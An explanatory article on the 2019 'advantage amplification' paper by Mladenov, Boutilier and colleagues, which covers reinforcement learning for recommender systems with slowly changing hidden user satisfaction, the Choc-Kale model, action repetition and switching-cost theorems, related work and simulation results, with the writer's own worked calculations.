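# Advantage amplification: Craig Boutilier and colleagues on learning long-term effects when users change slowly

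## Why slow changes in user satisfaction are hard to learn from

Advantage amplification is a machine-learning technique for training recommender systems when their effects on users build up slowly. A recommender system is software that chooses which few videos, songs, news stories or advertisements to show a user from a large collection. These systems have mostly aimed for an immediate reaction, such as a click or a view, but their operators often care more about what users do over months. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with long sequences of decisions, seems well suited to that goal. In *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (2019), presented at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Martin Mladenov, Ofer Meshi, Jayden Ooi, Dale Schuurmans and Craig Boutilier asked why it had worked only over very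 short periods. All five were then at Google AI, and Schuurmans was also at the University of Alberta. They argued that a single recommendation matters too little for an algorithm to distinguish its long-term value from errors in what the algorithm infers about the user. Their remedy is to make the system repeat its choices or to penalize it for changing them.

### Reinforcement learning with a hidden user

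In reinforcement learning, an algorithm takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. For a recommender system, the action is usually the item it shows, and the reward is a measure of engagement, such as clicks, views, minutes spent or purchases. A policy is a rule that specifies which action to take in each situation, or the probability of taking each action.

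Later rewards normally count for less than immediate ones. Each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, once for every step of delay. The algorithm therefore tries to maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now and r₁ the reward one step later. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away carries about 37 percent of the weight of an immediate one. By a common rule of thumb, the effective horizon is 1/(1−γ) steps, which is 100 in this case. For a reward 10,000 steps away to carry substantial weight, γ has to be about 0.9999.

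The Q-value of an action is the discounted total reward that the system can expect if it takes that action now and follows a given policy afterwards. An algorithm that had the right Q-values for the best policy could simply take the action with the highest one. Only the order of the Q-values matters for that choice, but when two actions have nearly equal Q-values, even a small estimation error can reverse their order.

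All of this is harder for a recommender system because it can't observe everything relevant about its surroundings. How satisfied a user is with the service, or what she might come to like, is a hidden (or latent) state that shapes her behaviour, but the system observes only her clicks and viewing times. The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which specifies the possible states, the available actions, how each action changes the state, what the system then observes and what reward follows. Since the state is hidden, the policy has to choose actions using the history of past actions and observations.

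### How slowly users change

Two experiments at Google persuaded Mladenov and colleagues that at least some hidden states change very slowly. In the better documented one, described in *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied ads on Google's search page. They examined what they call ads blindness and ads sightedness, a fall or a rise in users' underlying readiness to click on ads.

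Slow changes in users' habits are hard to measure with an ordinary A/B test, which shows two random groups of users different versions of a page and compares the results. If one group sees more ads for three months, the difference in clicks mixes the direct effect of the extra ads with any change in the users' habits. The direct effect is much larger, and it drifts with the seasons and with every other change to the system. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* reports that it was basically impossible to remove that drift by modeling it.

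They changed the experiment instead. After months of treating the two groups differently, they added a "post-period" in which both groups saw identical pages, so any remaining difference had to come from what the groups had seen earlier. This design gave no results until the treatment ended, so they added a second one. Each day they drew a new random set of browser cookies, their stand-in for users, and gave it the new treatment for that day only. Two groups therefore saw the same ads each day, but one had been seeing them for weeks and the other had seen almost only the old version. The difference in their behavior measured how much users' habits had changed by that day.

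Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads in this way. In each case, users' readiness to click drifted towards a new level, which was higher or lower depending on the quality of the ads they had seen. Exponential curves with a single shared learning rate fitted the drift reasonably well. Each study usually took about three months of treatment. The main driver was ad quality, which Hohnhold and colleagues measured by the relevance of the ad and the page it led to. In response to the results, Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click, and over two years it cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half.

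*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports similar evidence from an experiment on almost 35 million listeners of the music service Pandora. The experiment assigned them to nine groups with different amounts of advertising, the heaviest more than twice the lightest, and kept them there for 21 months. Listeners were three times as sensitive to the ad load as a month-long experiment would have suggested.

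The other experiment behind the 2019 paper took place on YouTube. Wilhelm, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes*, wanted to stop the homepage from filling with near-duplicates. A determinantal point process is a probability model over sets of items that gives a set lower probability the more alike its items are. They trained one on examples of users' preferences and used it to re-rank recommendations on live homepage traffic. Engagement rose substantially in both the short and the long term. Mladenov and colleagues reproduce the long-term curve beside the one for ads, as a second case of slow and persistent change. Wang, Banerjee and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Item Dissimilarities*, later diversified YouTube recommendations by users' reasons for visiting the site. In live experiments, this also raised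 both daily active users and reported enjoyment.

Both Google experiments show users changing slowly, but only the ads study shows a conflict between short-term and long-term results. More ads bring in more money at first but make users less willing to click later. On YouTube, diversity helped at both time scales, so optimizing for short-term engagement alone would also have favored it. Both curves are averages over whole populations, and an average can change smoothly even when individuals change abruptly at different times, as Mladenov and colleagues concede in a footnote. They argue that recommender systems mostly predict from coarse features that many users share, so the average is often the best model available.

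### Three difficulties that compound

Boutilier and colleagues infer from this evidence three reasons why learning goes badly at the event level, the time scale on which each recommendation is a separate decision.

One difficulty is that a policy can influence a user's hidden state over 10,000 to 100,000 steps, by Boutilier and colleagues' estimate. Each recommendation contributes only a little to that long-term change, and its effect on the immediate reward is often far larger. When an algorithm compares two items, it can detect immediately that one draws more clicks, while the other's benefit builds up in tiny amounts over months, mixed with the effects of thousands of other recommendations.

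User satisfaction is also a hidden state, so the system has to estimate it from behaviour. Exact estimation is infeasible except in special cases, so the system has to use an approximation. Collecting more data won't remove the resulting error, because the error comes from what the approximation leaves out.

A single click or viewing time is also weak evidence of a user's satisfaction, because satisfaction affects it only slightly and many other things affect it too. *RECSIM* (Ie, Hsu and colleagues, 2019), a paper Mladenov and Boutilier co-wrote on a simulation platform for recommender systems, gives the example of a listener who switches off a recommended song. She may have disliked it, or her doorbell may have rung. Another Google team had the same problem when it tried to get users to come back to a platform more often. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*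 (Xu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) describes the link between a single recommendation and such long-term outcomes as weak, and the outcomes as sparse.

Each of these problems would be manageable alone. Long horizons are easier to handle if the system can observe the user's state changing, and noise matters less if the effects are large. Together, they mean the algorithm has to detect very small differences that are smaller than its measurement errors.

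### The Choc-Kale model

Mladenov and colleagues studied the problem using a simulated user and two kinds of item. "Choc" items, short for chocolate, represent manipulative, provocative or distracting content that is immediately appealing but lowers engagement over time. "Kale" items attract less engagement at first but raise it later. The system's reward is always engagement, which may differ from what is good for the user.

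The user carries a running balance of past recommendations, her net positive exposure p. Each new recommendation shrinks the old balance by a factor β and then adds or subtracts 1:

- after Kale, p becomes βp + 1;
- after Choc, p becomes βp − 1.

Satisfaction is an S-shaped function of that balance, s = 1/(1 + e^(−τp)), which runs between 0 and 1 and equals one half when p is zero. The parameter τ sets how steeply satisfaction responds. Engagement with an item is random, with a mean of 8s for Choc and 2s for Kale and a standard deviation of 0.5. So at any level of satisfaction Choc earns four times as much as Kale on the spot, but satisfaction multiplies both. The authors set β = 0.9 and τ = 0.25, which keeps p between −10 and 10. (β describes how fast the user forgets, and has nothing to do with γ, the system's discount on future rewards.)

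The paper also gives a one-line formula that computes the next value of s directly from the current one. The formula contains log(1 − 1/s), and 1 − 1/s is negative for any s between 0 and 1, so the rule for p is the one to use.

The figures in the rest of this example, up to the authors' own simulations, are a direct calculation from those equations and do not come from the paper. Start with a user at p = 0, where satisfaction is 0.5. Choc earns 4 on average and Kale earns 1. If the system keeps showing Choc, its average earnings per step slide from 4 to 3.5, then 3.1, then 2.7. If it keeps showing Kale they creep up from 1 to 1.1 and then 1.2. From the ninth recommendation on, Kale brings in more per step, but it takes about two dozen before its running total catches up. In the long run, fixed patterns settle at these averages:

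| Repeating pattern | Average satisfaction | Average engagement per step |
|---|---|---|
| Choc only | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| Kale only | 0.92 | 1.85 |
| Kale, Choc | 0.50 | 2.60 |
| Kale, Kale, Choc | 0.70 | 2.86 |
| Kale, Kale, Kale, Choc | 0.78 | 2.77 |

Choc alone is the worst of the five by a wide margin, even though Choc gives the higher immediate reward at every step. Kale alone keeps the user happiest but earns much less than a mixture, because the system builds up satisfaction and never uses it to earn more from Choc. A mixture of two Kales to each Choc does best here.

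The differences between whole patterns are therefore large, but those between single recommendations are very small. Suppose a user has settled into the cycle of Kale, Kale, Choc, and the system once shows Choc in place of the first Kale, then carries on as before. That step yields 5.26 instead of 1.32, a gain of about 3.95. Her exposure is then lower than it would have been, by 2 at first, then by 1.8, then by 1.62, and so on. As a result, the next Kale yields 0.23 less and the next Choc 0.77 less, and later losses dwindle over several dozen steps. Without discounting, the losses add up to about 4.27. The swap therefore lowers total engagement by about 0.3, which is less than the standard deviation of the noise in one engagement reading. With γ = 0.99, the later losses shrink to about 3.9, and the two choices are almost equal in value.

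Mladenov and colleagues calculated the Q-values for Choc and Kale across the whole range of satisfaction. Kale is the better choice when satisfaction is low and Choc is better above a certain level, but the two Q-values are close throughout. They then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the system's reading of satisfaction and ran a standard learning algorithm ten times. They report that the learned Q-values for Choc and Kale were essentially indistinguishable at all but the highest levels of satisfaction, and that the resulting policies were extremely poor.

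This simulated user's satisfaction also changes faster than a real user's, which makes the changes easier to learn from. With β = 0.9, a recommendation loses more than half its influence on exposure within seven steps, so her satisfaction adjusts over a few dozen recommendations. Boutilier and colleagues put the figure for real users at tens of thousands. If the same change in satisfaction were spread over that many recommendations, each one would contribute even less to it.

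## How repeating an action makes its effect visible

A larger error can reverse the order of Q-values that are further apart. Mladenov and colleagues therefore compare the difference in value between the two best actions with the error that comes from not seeing the user's state.

### When an error changes the choice

A recommender system keeps a summary of what it has shown a user and how she responded. The paper calls this summary the belief state, b. Ideally, b lists the probability of each possible hidden state, and the system updates it after every click. In practice, it may be just the last few items or the internal state of a neural network.

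The advantage of a belief state is A(b) = Q\*(b, a₁) − Q\*(b, a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are the best and second-best actions, and the star means that the system acts optimally afterwards. If showing Kale has a total value of 250.3 and showing Choc has a total value of 250.0, the advantage is 0.3, which is the value lost by showing Choc once and then acting optimally.

Mladenov and colleagues measure the quality of the belief state using a definition from *On Overfitting and Asymptotic Bias in Batch Reinforcement Learning with Partial Observability*, by François-Lavet, Rabusseau and colleagues (2017). A summary of the history is ε-sufficient if, for every possible history, the probabilities it gives for the hidden states are within ε of those the full history gives. Suppose the full history gives a 70 percent chance that a user is satisfied, and the summary gives 65 percent. François-Lavet and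 colleagues add up the differences over both states, which gives 0.10. Mladenov and colleagues use the total variation distance, which is usually defined as half that sum, or 0.05 here.

An imperfect summary groups users with different histories. François-Lavet and colleagues proved that if two histories share a summary, their true Q-values differ by at most ε·r_max/(1−γ), where r_max is the largest reward possible in one step. The learning algorithm can give both histories only one estimate. It also computes each estimate partly from its estimates for the next step, so errors accumulate over the horizon and add a second factor of 1/(1−γ). Mladenov and colleagues therefore bound δ, the largest error in any Q-value, by ε·r_max/(1−γ)².

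The two estimates can be wrong in opposite directions. If the true values are 10 and 9 and the error is at most 0.6, the algorithm may estimate the better action at 9.4 and the worse one at 9.6. In general, the worse action can get the higher estimate wherever A(b) is below 2δ. Each such mistake loses less than 2δ in value, but a system that keeps returning to such states keeps making it, and the total loss can reach about 2δ/(1−γ).

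The limit on δ grows with the square of the horizon, while the largest possible total reward grows only in proportion to the horizon. With γ = 0.99, r_max = 1 and ε = 0.001, δ can be as large as 10, while the total reward is at most 100. With γ = 0.9999, the limit exceeds the largest possible total reward whenever ε is above 0.0001, so it is no longer informative. These are worst cases, and François-Lavet and colleagues call their bounds loose.

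More data of the same kind does not remove this error. If the system records only whether the user clicked on the last item, a contented user and a fed-up one who both clicked look the same, and the learned Q-value is an average over the two. More data makes the average more precise, but it is still wrong for each user. The average also depends on how often the policy that collected the data produced each kind of user, so it can be wrong in a different way when a new policy replaces that one.

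François-Lavet and colleagues separate this bias from overfitting, the extra loss from having too few records. Their bound on overfitting shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of records for each combination of summary and action. Their bound on the bias, 2ε·r_max/(1−γ)³, doesn't contain n. A richer summary reduces the bias but increases overfitting. They tested this on 50 small random POMDPs, with policies that used the last one, two or three observations. The shortest memory did best when there were few recorded trajectories, and longer memories did better as the number grew. More data can therefore help indirectly, if designers use it to support a richer summary.

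### Signal and noise

The paper's signal-to-noise ratio compares the largest advantage anywhere with the largest one that belief-state error could still hide:

signal-to-noise ratio = (largest A(b)) / (largest A(b) that is no more than 2δ) − 1

Here δ stands at its upper limit, ε·r_max/(1−γ)². If every advantage is above 2δ, the paper treats the denominator as zero and the ratio as infinite. Three patterns of advantages matter for the argument:

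| Advantages across belief states | Signal-to-noise ratio | Loss from belief-state error |
|---|---|---|
| All above 2δ | Infinite | None |
| All somewhat below 2δ | 0 | Up to about 2δ/(1−γ) |
| Each either below σ or above Σ, where σ is far below 2δ and Σ is at least 2δ | More than Σ/σ − 1 | At most σ/(1−γ) |

When every advantage is either negligible or large, the system still makes mistakes, but only where they lose very little value. With γ = 0.99, 2δ = 1 and σ = 0.01, the total loss is at most 1, whereas it could be about 100 if all advantages were just under 2δ.

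Mladenov and colleagues argue that advantages in practical recommender systems are often small in most states but too large to ignore. Their evidence is the Choc-Kale model, and they do not measure advantages in a real service.

The ratio is a crude measure because it depends on only two advantages and not on how often the system meets each state. Suppose one rare state has an advantage of 90 and every other state has an advantage of 0.9. The rare state raises the ratio to 99, but if 2δ = 1, the system can still choose wrongly in all the other states.

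An earlier analysis does take frequency into account. In *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, Farahmand (2011) called the same difference between the two best actions the "action gap" and pointed out that an error smaller than half the gap does no harm. For problems with two actions, Farahmand assumed that the probability of meeting a gap between 0 and t is at most c·t^ζ for some constants c and ζ. The loss is then at most proportional to the largest estimation error raised to the power 1 + ζ, so if ζ = 1, halving the error cuts the bound on the loss to a quarter. In a 500-state example with γ = 0.95, each round of calculation reduced the error in the values by about 5 percent and the loss from acting on them by about 9 percent.

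### Holding an action for k steps

Since the error is hard to reduce, Mladenov and colleagues enlarge the advantages. Under temporal aggregation, the system chooses an action once every k steps and repeats it in between.

Suppose Kale is the best choice for the next five steps. Repeating it for all five loses no value, because the optimal policy would do the same, while repeating Choc means making five mistakes in a row. The paper's proof shows that the difference in value between the two repeated actions is the discounted sum of the single-step advantages that the system gives up. If each of these is 0.3 and γ = 0.99, the sum is about 1.47. With 2δ = 1, belief-state error could hide the single-step difference of 0.3 but not the difference of 1.47.

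The argument requires the best action to stay best, and smoothness limits how quickly that can change. A problem is L-smooth if an action's optimal Q-value changes by at most L from one step to the next. As written, the paper's definition covers only the action just taken, but the proofs apply it to the other actions too. In the worst case, the best action's value falls by L at each step while another action's rises by L, so the gap shrinks by 2L per step. An advantage of at least 2kL therefore lasts for k steps.

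A real system can't repeat actions only where this condition holds, because it would need to know the advantages already. It has to repeat them everywhere, and sometimes it will be stuck with an action that is no longer the best. Theorem 1 limits the cost. Let V\*(b) be the highest total reward that any policy can expect from b, and V^{×k}\*(b) the highest that a policy can expect if it must hold each action for k steps. Then for every b:

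|V\*(b) − V^{×k}\*(b)| ≤ 2kL/(1−γ)

To prove this, Mladenov and colleagues construct a simple policy that obeys the restriction. Every k steps, it takes the action that the unrestricted optimal policy would take, and repeats it until the next decision. If the action's advantage is at least 2kL, it stays best throughout and the policy loses nothing. If the advantage is smaller, another action may become better, but by no more than 2kL. A loss of 2kL at every step, with discounting, adds up to 2kL/(1−γ). The best repeating policy does at least as well as this one.

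The bound in Theorem 1 is loose. At k = 1 the system can change its action at every step and loses nothing, but the formula still gives 2L/(1−γ). The proof counts a loss of 2kL at every step, although the loss from holding an action grows only gradually. With γ = 0.99, k = 5 and L = 0.001, the bound is 1.0. If the loss is counted step by step, from zero at the start of each block to 2(k−1)L at its end, the same argument gives a bound of 0.40.

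### How much amplification the theorem guarantees

Theorem 2 combines the gain from repetition with this cost. In any belief state where A(b) is at least 2kL, the advantage of the repeated best action over any other repeated action is at least

A(b)·(1−γᵏ)/(1−γ) − 2L·(γ − (1+k−γk)γᵏ⁺¹)/(1−γ)² − 2kL/(1−γ)

The first term is the original advantage added up over k steps. The second allows for the advantage shrinking during those steps, and the third is the loss from Theorem 1. With γ = 0.99, k = 5 and L = 0.001, the three terms come to 4.90·A − 0.03 − 1.00, or about 4.90·A − 1.03. An advantage of 0.5 becomes at least 1.42, nearly three times as large. The theorem doesn't guarantee any gain for advantages below about 0.26, and the guaranteed figure is negative for those below about 0.21, even though the theorem applies to any advantage of 0.01 or more.

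Nearly all of the subtraction comes from 2kL/(1−γ), and that term grows with the horizon. The multiplier on A never exceeds k. Keeping k = 5 and L = 0.001 gives:

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Guaranteed advantage | A needed for a guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 4.90·A − 1.03 | above 0.26 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4.99·A − 10.03 | above 2.5 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 5.00·A − 100.03 | above 25 |

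So the guarantee is weakest at the long horizons the method was designed for. Part of this weakness comes from the proof, which subtracts the whole loss from the better action and nothing from the worse one, even though the system must repeat its later actions in either case.

Mladenov and colleagues also work out how much belief-state error is tolerable in the amplified problem when the original advantage is above 2kL/(1−γ). In the example with γ = 0.99, that threshold is 1.0, and repetition raises an advantage of 1.0 to at least 3.87. If r_max is 1, the system can then choose correctly with ε up to about 0.00019, compared with 0.00005 without repetition.

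Corollary 1 shows that as L approaches zero, both subtractions vanish, the best repeating policy becomes nearly as good as the best unrestricted one, and repetition enlarges the advantage in every state. But L measures how fast Q-values change, which can stay about the same even when users change more slowly. Suppose each recommendation shifts a user's satisfaction by a thousandth as much as before, but the shift lasts a thousand times as long. If the horizon is long enough to count the whole effect, the Q-values still change by about as much per step. L becomes small if users change slowly compared with the horizon, but then the system gives little weight to the long-term effects it is supposed to learn.

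In the Choc-Kale model, the bound is far above the actual loss. Direct calculation gives an L of at least 0.6, because one Choc at an exposure of 3 lowers the expected engagement with the next Choc by that much. With γ = 0.99 and k = 5, Theorem 1 then allows a loss of about 600, roughly twice the long-run total of 286 that the pattern Kale, Kale, Choc earns. A system that chooses every five steps can instead repeat ten Kales followed by five Chocs, which earns 2.76 per step, compared with 2.86 for Kale, Kale, Choc. The total loss is about 10. The theorems establish that repetition is safe when L is small enough, but they do not explain why the loss is so small in this example.

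### Earlier and later work on repeated actions

Planning researchers had long combined actions into larger units, called "macros". *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) traces them to work on classical planning in 1972. *Hierarchical Solution of Markov Decision Processes using Macro-actions* (Hauskrecht, Meuleau, Kaelbling, Dean and Boutilier, 1998) helped extend them to decisions under uncertainty. It divided the possible states into regions and treated a ready-made policy for crossing each region as a single action, so the planner had to make decisions only at the boundaries. In 1999 Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh published the options framework. An option consists of the states in which it may start, a policy to follow, and a rule for stopping, so holding one action for k steps is a very simple option.

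Researchers mostly used these methods to organize long tasks, for example by breaking them into subgoals. Mladenov and colleagues instead use repetition to tell good behaviour from bad when the state is uncertain. They credit Daniel and colleagues (2016) with suggesting informally that deciding less often could improve the signal-to-noise ratio, but knew of no earlier formal analysis.

Another line of work enlarges the action gap without restricting what the system does. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) gives an example much like Choc and Kale. An agent can abstain or eat cake, which is pleasant but has an even chance of leading to a permanently bad state. Abstaining is better, but only by a small amount g, because the ordinary Q-value of eating cake assumes that the agent eats it once and then always abstains. If the value assumes that the agent eats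 cake every time it is in the original state, the gap grows to g/(1−γ/2), which is almost 2g when γ is close to 1.

Bellemare and colleagues built this assumption into the learning rule and proved that the best policy stays the same. Their rule improved control of a simulated bicycle, a task in which the agent makes a decision every hundredth of a second, and related rules outperformed a standard algorithm on Atari games. The agent can still change its action at any time, so it avoids the loss in Theorem 1. However, the basic rule widens the gap only where an action can leave the state unchanged or where the algorithm groups similar states together.

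One can also reduce the error itself. In *DynaMITE-RL*, which Boutilier co-wrote, Liang, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) try to infer hidden states that change at varying rates. They divide experience into sessions in which the hidden state stays fixed, and make the system's estimate consistent within each session.

The argument so far doesn't determine how long to hold an action. Metelli, Mazzolini and colleagues studied that choice in *Control Frequency Adaptation via Action Persistence in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020), for problems where the system can observe the state. A larger k lowers the best achievable performance but reduces their bound on the learning error. One reason is that the system makes fewer decisions within the same horizon, about 20 instead of 100 when γ = 0.99 and k = 5. Applying the same reasoning to belief-state error would cut the limit on δ to about a fifth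 in this example, but Theorem 2 doesn't account for this benefit.

Their bound on the loss assumes that the state moves only a limited distance per step, which expresses slow change more directly than L-smoothness does. However, it also requires γ(L_P + 1) to be below 1, where L_P measures how much of the difference between two situations carries over to the next step. In a slowly changing system nearly all of it carries over, so L_P is close to 1 and γ would have to be below about one half, which means the bound doesn't cover long horizons either.

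The bounds contain quantities that are unknown in practice, so Metelli and colleagues choose k by a rule of thumb. They learn a policy for each candidate k from the same data, estimate its return, and subtract a penalty for inconsistencies in its Q-values. On Cartpole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the average return was 170 with k = 1, 240 with k = 4 and 10 with k = 8, and the rule selected k = 4 every time. In a trading task based on real market prices, holding actions longer helped when there were few recorded trajectories, but k = 1 was best when there were many. Repetition in that task mainly compensated for a shortage of data, whereas Mladenov and colleagues use it against belief-state error.

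## Charging for changes of action, and the simulation results

Fixed repetition has two practical drawbacks. To learn the value of repeating an action, a system should ideally train on data from a policy that also repeated its actions. And once the system has chosen an action, it can't respond to a sudden change until the k steps are over. Mladenov and colleagues therefore propose an alternative that lets the system change its action at any time but penalizes each change.

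Special training data is needed because the user's state is hidden. If a system can observe the state, each record contains the user's state, the action, the reward and the next state. An algorithm can then chain records from different users to work out what five Kales in a row would do. Metelli and colleagues' algorithm uses this principle. It performs one ordinary update of the Q-values and then k − 1 updates that keep the action fixed, so it learns the values of repeated actions from data in which the action changed freely.

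Chaining records can go wrong when the state is hidden. Suppose one record ends with an estimated satisfaction of 0.6 and another begins with the same estimate. The first user's true satisfaction may be 0.5 and the second's 0.7, so the chain describes a history that no user had.

Sudden changes are a problem because they break the smoothness assumption. A rare event might briefly make the current action worse than the alternative by 4 units per step. The system can easily detect a gap that large without repeating actions, despite belief-state error. But if it must repeat the current action for four more steps, it loses 16 units before it can switch.

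### How the penalty works

Under a switching cost, the system maximizes the expected discounted sum of

r_t − T·1[a_t ≠ a_{t−1}]

where the last factor is 1 if the action has changed since the previous step and 0 if it hasn't. The penalty is fictitious: it affects what the system learns to do, but nobody pays it. With T = 1, responding to the rare event costs 1 to change the action and 1 to change back, which is far less than 16.

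The previous action has to become part of the state, because the value of an action now depends on it. In the Choc-Kale model, for instance, a system could show Kale until satisfaction rises to about 0.83, then Choc until it falls to about 0.48. At a satisfaction of 0.65, it shows Kale while satisfaction is rising and Choc while it is falling, so satisfaction alone doesn't determine the choice.

By direct calculation, that rule produces the cycle of ten Kales followed by five Chocs, which earns 2.76 per step before penalties, compared with 2.86 for Kale, Kale, Choc. Each cycle contains two changes of action, but the longer cycle spreads them over fifteen steps and the shorter one over three, so with T = 1 the longer cycle earns 2.63 per step after penalties and the shorter one 2.19.

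The penalty thus encourages repetition without fixing the number of steps. The system keeps an action until the accumulated gain from changing exceeds T, which may take many steps if the gain grows slowly, or one step if it is large.

However, the penalty doesn't enlarge every advantage. Suppose that Kale will be the better choice for a long time, each Choc loses 0.3, T = 1 and γ = 0.99. If the system is already showing Kale, switching to Choc for one step loses 0.3 and adds penalties of 1 for the change and 0.99 for the change back, so Kale's advantage rises to 2.29. If the system is showing Choc, it will incur the penalty sooner or later, and waiting one step reduces that penalty by 0.01 through discounting. The advantage of changing now is therefore 0.29, slightly less than without a penalty. The penalty makes it harder for an estimation error to move the system off a good action, but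 it doesn't make a bad action easier to detect. Holding each action for five steps instead raises the advantage to 1.47 in both cases.

### What the theorems guarantee for two actions

Theorem 3 limits what the best policy under the penalty can lose compared with the unrestricted optimal policy. The loss is less than 2κL/(1−γ), which is the bound of Theorem 1 with κ in place of the fixed number of steps k. Here κ is the time it takes for the loss from holding an action to reach T if the Q-values move apart as fast as L-smoothness allows. The gap then grows by 2L per step, so κ satisfies

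2L(γ + 2γ² + … + κγ^κ) = T

Mladenov and colleagues solve this equation with the Lambert W function, the inverse of x·eˣ. The holding time κ is roughly √(T/L) when it is short compared with the horizon, so quadrupling the penalty then about doubles κ.

With γ = 0.99 and L = 0.001, a penalty T of 0.029 gives κ = 5 and a bound of 1.0, the same bound as repeating every action five times. A penalty of 1 gives a κ of about 35 and a bound of 7.0. If T is above 19.8, the equation has no solution because the total loss from never changing the action is less than T, so the system may keep one action forever.

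By Theorem 4, if a state's advantage in the original problem is at least (1 + 1/(1−γ))·2κL, its advantage under the penalty is at least 2T. In the example with T = 1, an original advantage of 7.1 or more guarantees an advantage of at least 2 under the penalty. For every choice of T, L and γ, 2T is below the threshold for the original advantage. Theorem 4 therefore guarantees only that a large advantage will not fall below 2T, although Mladenov and colleagues present it as an amplification result.

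Both theorems cover only problems with two actions, such as Choc and Kale, whereas real recommender systems choose among many items. The extended version of the paper, posted in May 2019, states this limit only for Theorem 3. The proceedings version, published that August, states it for Theorem 4 as well.

### Testing the remedies on noisy satisfaction

In their main experiment, Mladenov and colleagues applied both remedies to the Choc-Kale model. They added random noise to the system's reading of satisfaction and varied its strength. The learning algorithm sorted the readings into 50 buckets and estimated each action's Q-value in each bucket. For every setting, the researchers trained ten policies, each on 30,000 single recommendations with randomly chosen actions. They then measured each policy's discounted return over 100 simulated runs of 1,000 steps.

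They tested repetition with k = 3 and k = 5, at γ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99, and they tested switching costs of 1, 2 and 3. At γ = 0.99, repetition improved returns by up to nearly a factor of 2. Ie and colleagues describe the resulting policies as almost identical in quality to those learned when satisfaction is fully observable. Switching costs improved returns more modestly, but Mladenov and colleagues show those results only for γ = 0.95, so they can't be compared directly with the factor of 2.

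In the extended version, Mladenov and colleagues add that policies with too strong a penalty did worse than policies with none. They seem more likely to have done worse because the penalty made learning harder, for example by discouraging the system from leaving a bad action, than because the system lost flexibility. Even with T = 3, a system that knew the user's satisfaction could use the cycle of ten Kales and five Chocs, which gives up little engagement.

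The unaided algorithm did worse than random policies that ignore its noisy reading of the user's satisfaction. By direct calculation, choosing between Choc and Kale with a coin flip earns 2.5 per step, and showing Choc at random one time in three earns about 2.7. If repetition nearly doubled returns, and the improved policies earned no more than the roughly 2.86 per step of repeating Kale, Kale, Choc, then the unaided policies earned at most about 1.5. Much of the benefit of repetition in this test may therefore come from avoiding very bad policies, such as showing Choc nearly all the time, rather than from responding more accurately to the user.

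Mladenov and colleagues acknowledge that random choice can help when state estimates are poor. As an extension, they suggest letting the system choose actions by probability and penalizing it for changing those probabilities abruptly between steps.

The experiment also lacks a comparison with an algorithm that averages several readings. The noise is independent at each step, so averaging the last five readings would reduce a standard deviation of 0.3 to about 0.13, although satisfaction would change somewhat over those steps. In a real service, an estimate may leave out the same information about a user every time, and averaging would not correct that error.

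In another experiment, the system had less direct control. Each item had a "kaleness" score between 0 and 1, and at every step the simulation drew seven items with scores centered on that of the last item the user consumed. The system chose a target score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and presented the items in a way that nudged the user towards it. The user then picked an item at random, with probability proportional to exp(−d/0.2), where d is the distance between the item's score and the target. If one item was 0.2 closer to the target than another, the user was about 2.7 times as likely to pick it.

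A single decision has less effect here than in the two-item model. If the user has just consumed something close to pure Choc, most of the seven items will also be close to Choc, and even a target of 1 can move her only part of the way. Mladenov and colleagues compared repetition for three and five steps with no repetition, again at γ = 0.95, and found improvements similar to those in the two-item model. They reported results for switching costs only in the two-item model.

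### Repetition also changed the training data

Repetition may have done better than the switching cost partly because it was trained on different data. All the algorithms explored by choosing actions at random. The ones that learned about repeated actions held each random choice for three or five steps, while the ones with a switching cost made a new random choice at every step. Mladenov and colleagues suggest that repetition helped both by enlarging advantages and by producing better data.

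The model's equations show how large the second effect could be. When the system chooses at random at every step, Kales and Chocs mostly cancel out, and satisfaction stays near one half with a standard deviation of about 0.13. When it holds each random choice for five steps, the standard deviation at the points where it chooses again is about 0.26. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, true differences in satisfaction account for about a sixth of the variance in the readings in the first case and about two fifths in the second. Holding each random choice therefore makes each reading more informative, even without any change in the advantages.

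A drawback of repetition is that it leaves fewer decisions to learn from. With k = 5, a training run of 30,000 recommendations contains only 6,000 decisions, an average of 60 for each combination of bucket and action, compared with 300 without repetition. Repetition still improved the results.

One could separate the two benefits by training the switching-cost algorithm on data with repeated actions, or by training an algorithm without either remedy on the same data. Mladenov and colleagues report neither test. Their results show that the whole procedure works in the simulation, but not how much of the improvement comes from advantage amplification.

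### Comparing Theorem 1 with the simulation

Theorem 1's bound is also far above the actual loss at γ = 0.95, where the effective horizon is 20 steps. The table compares the bound with the long-run loss of a suitable cycle, with L = 0.6, about its lowest possible value in the Choc-Kale model. The figures are direct calculations and do not come from the paper.

| Steps per decision | Cycle | Engagement per step | Loss over 20 steps | Loss allowed by Theorem 1 |
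|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kale, Kale, Choc | 2.86 | – | – |
| 3 | Six Kales, three Chocs | 2.82 | About 0.7 | At least 72 |
| 5 | Ten Kales, five Chocs | 2.76 | About 2 | At least 119 |

Kale, Kale, Choc earns only about 57 over the whole horizon, so a guarantee that the loss will not exceed 119 is uninformative. With the same L, Theorem 3 gives tighter bounds of about 22 for T = 1 and about 45 for T = 3, both still large shares of 57.

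Repetition reduces engagement so little here because engagement depends mainly on the proportion of Kale to Choc, and both longer cycles keep it at two to one. They lose a little engagement because satisfaction falls during a run of Chocs, so the later ones generate less. L-smoothness doesn't capture this, so the proof has to assume that the Q-values keep moving in the most harmful direction.

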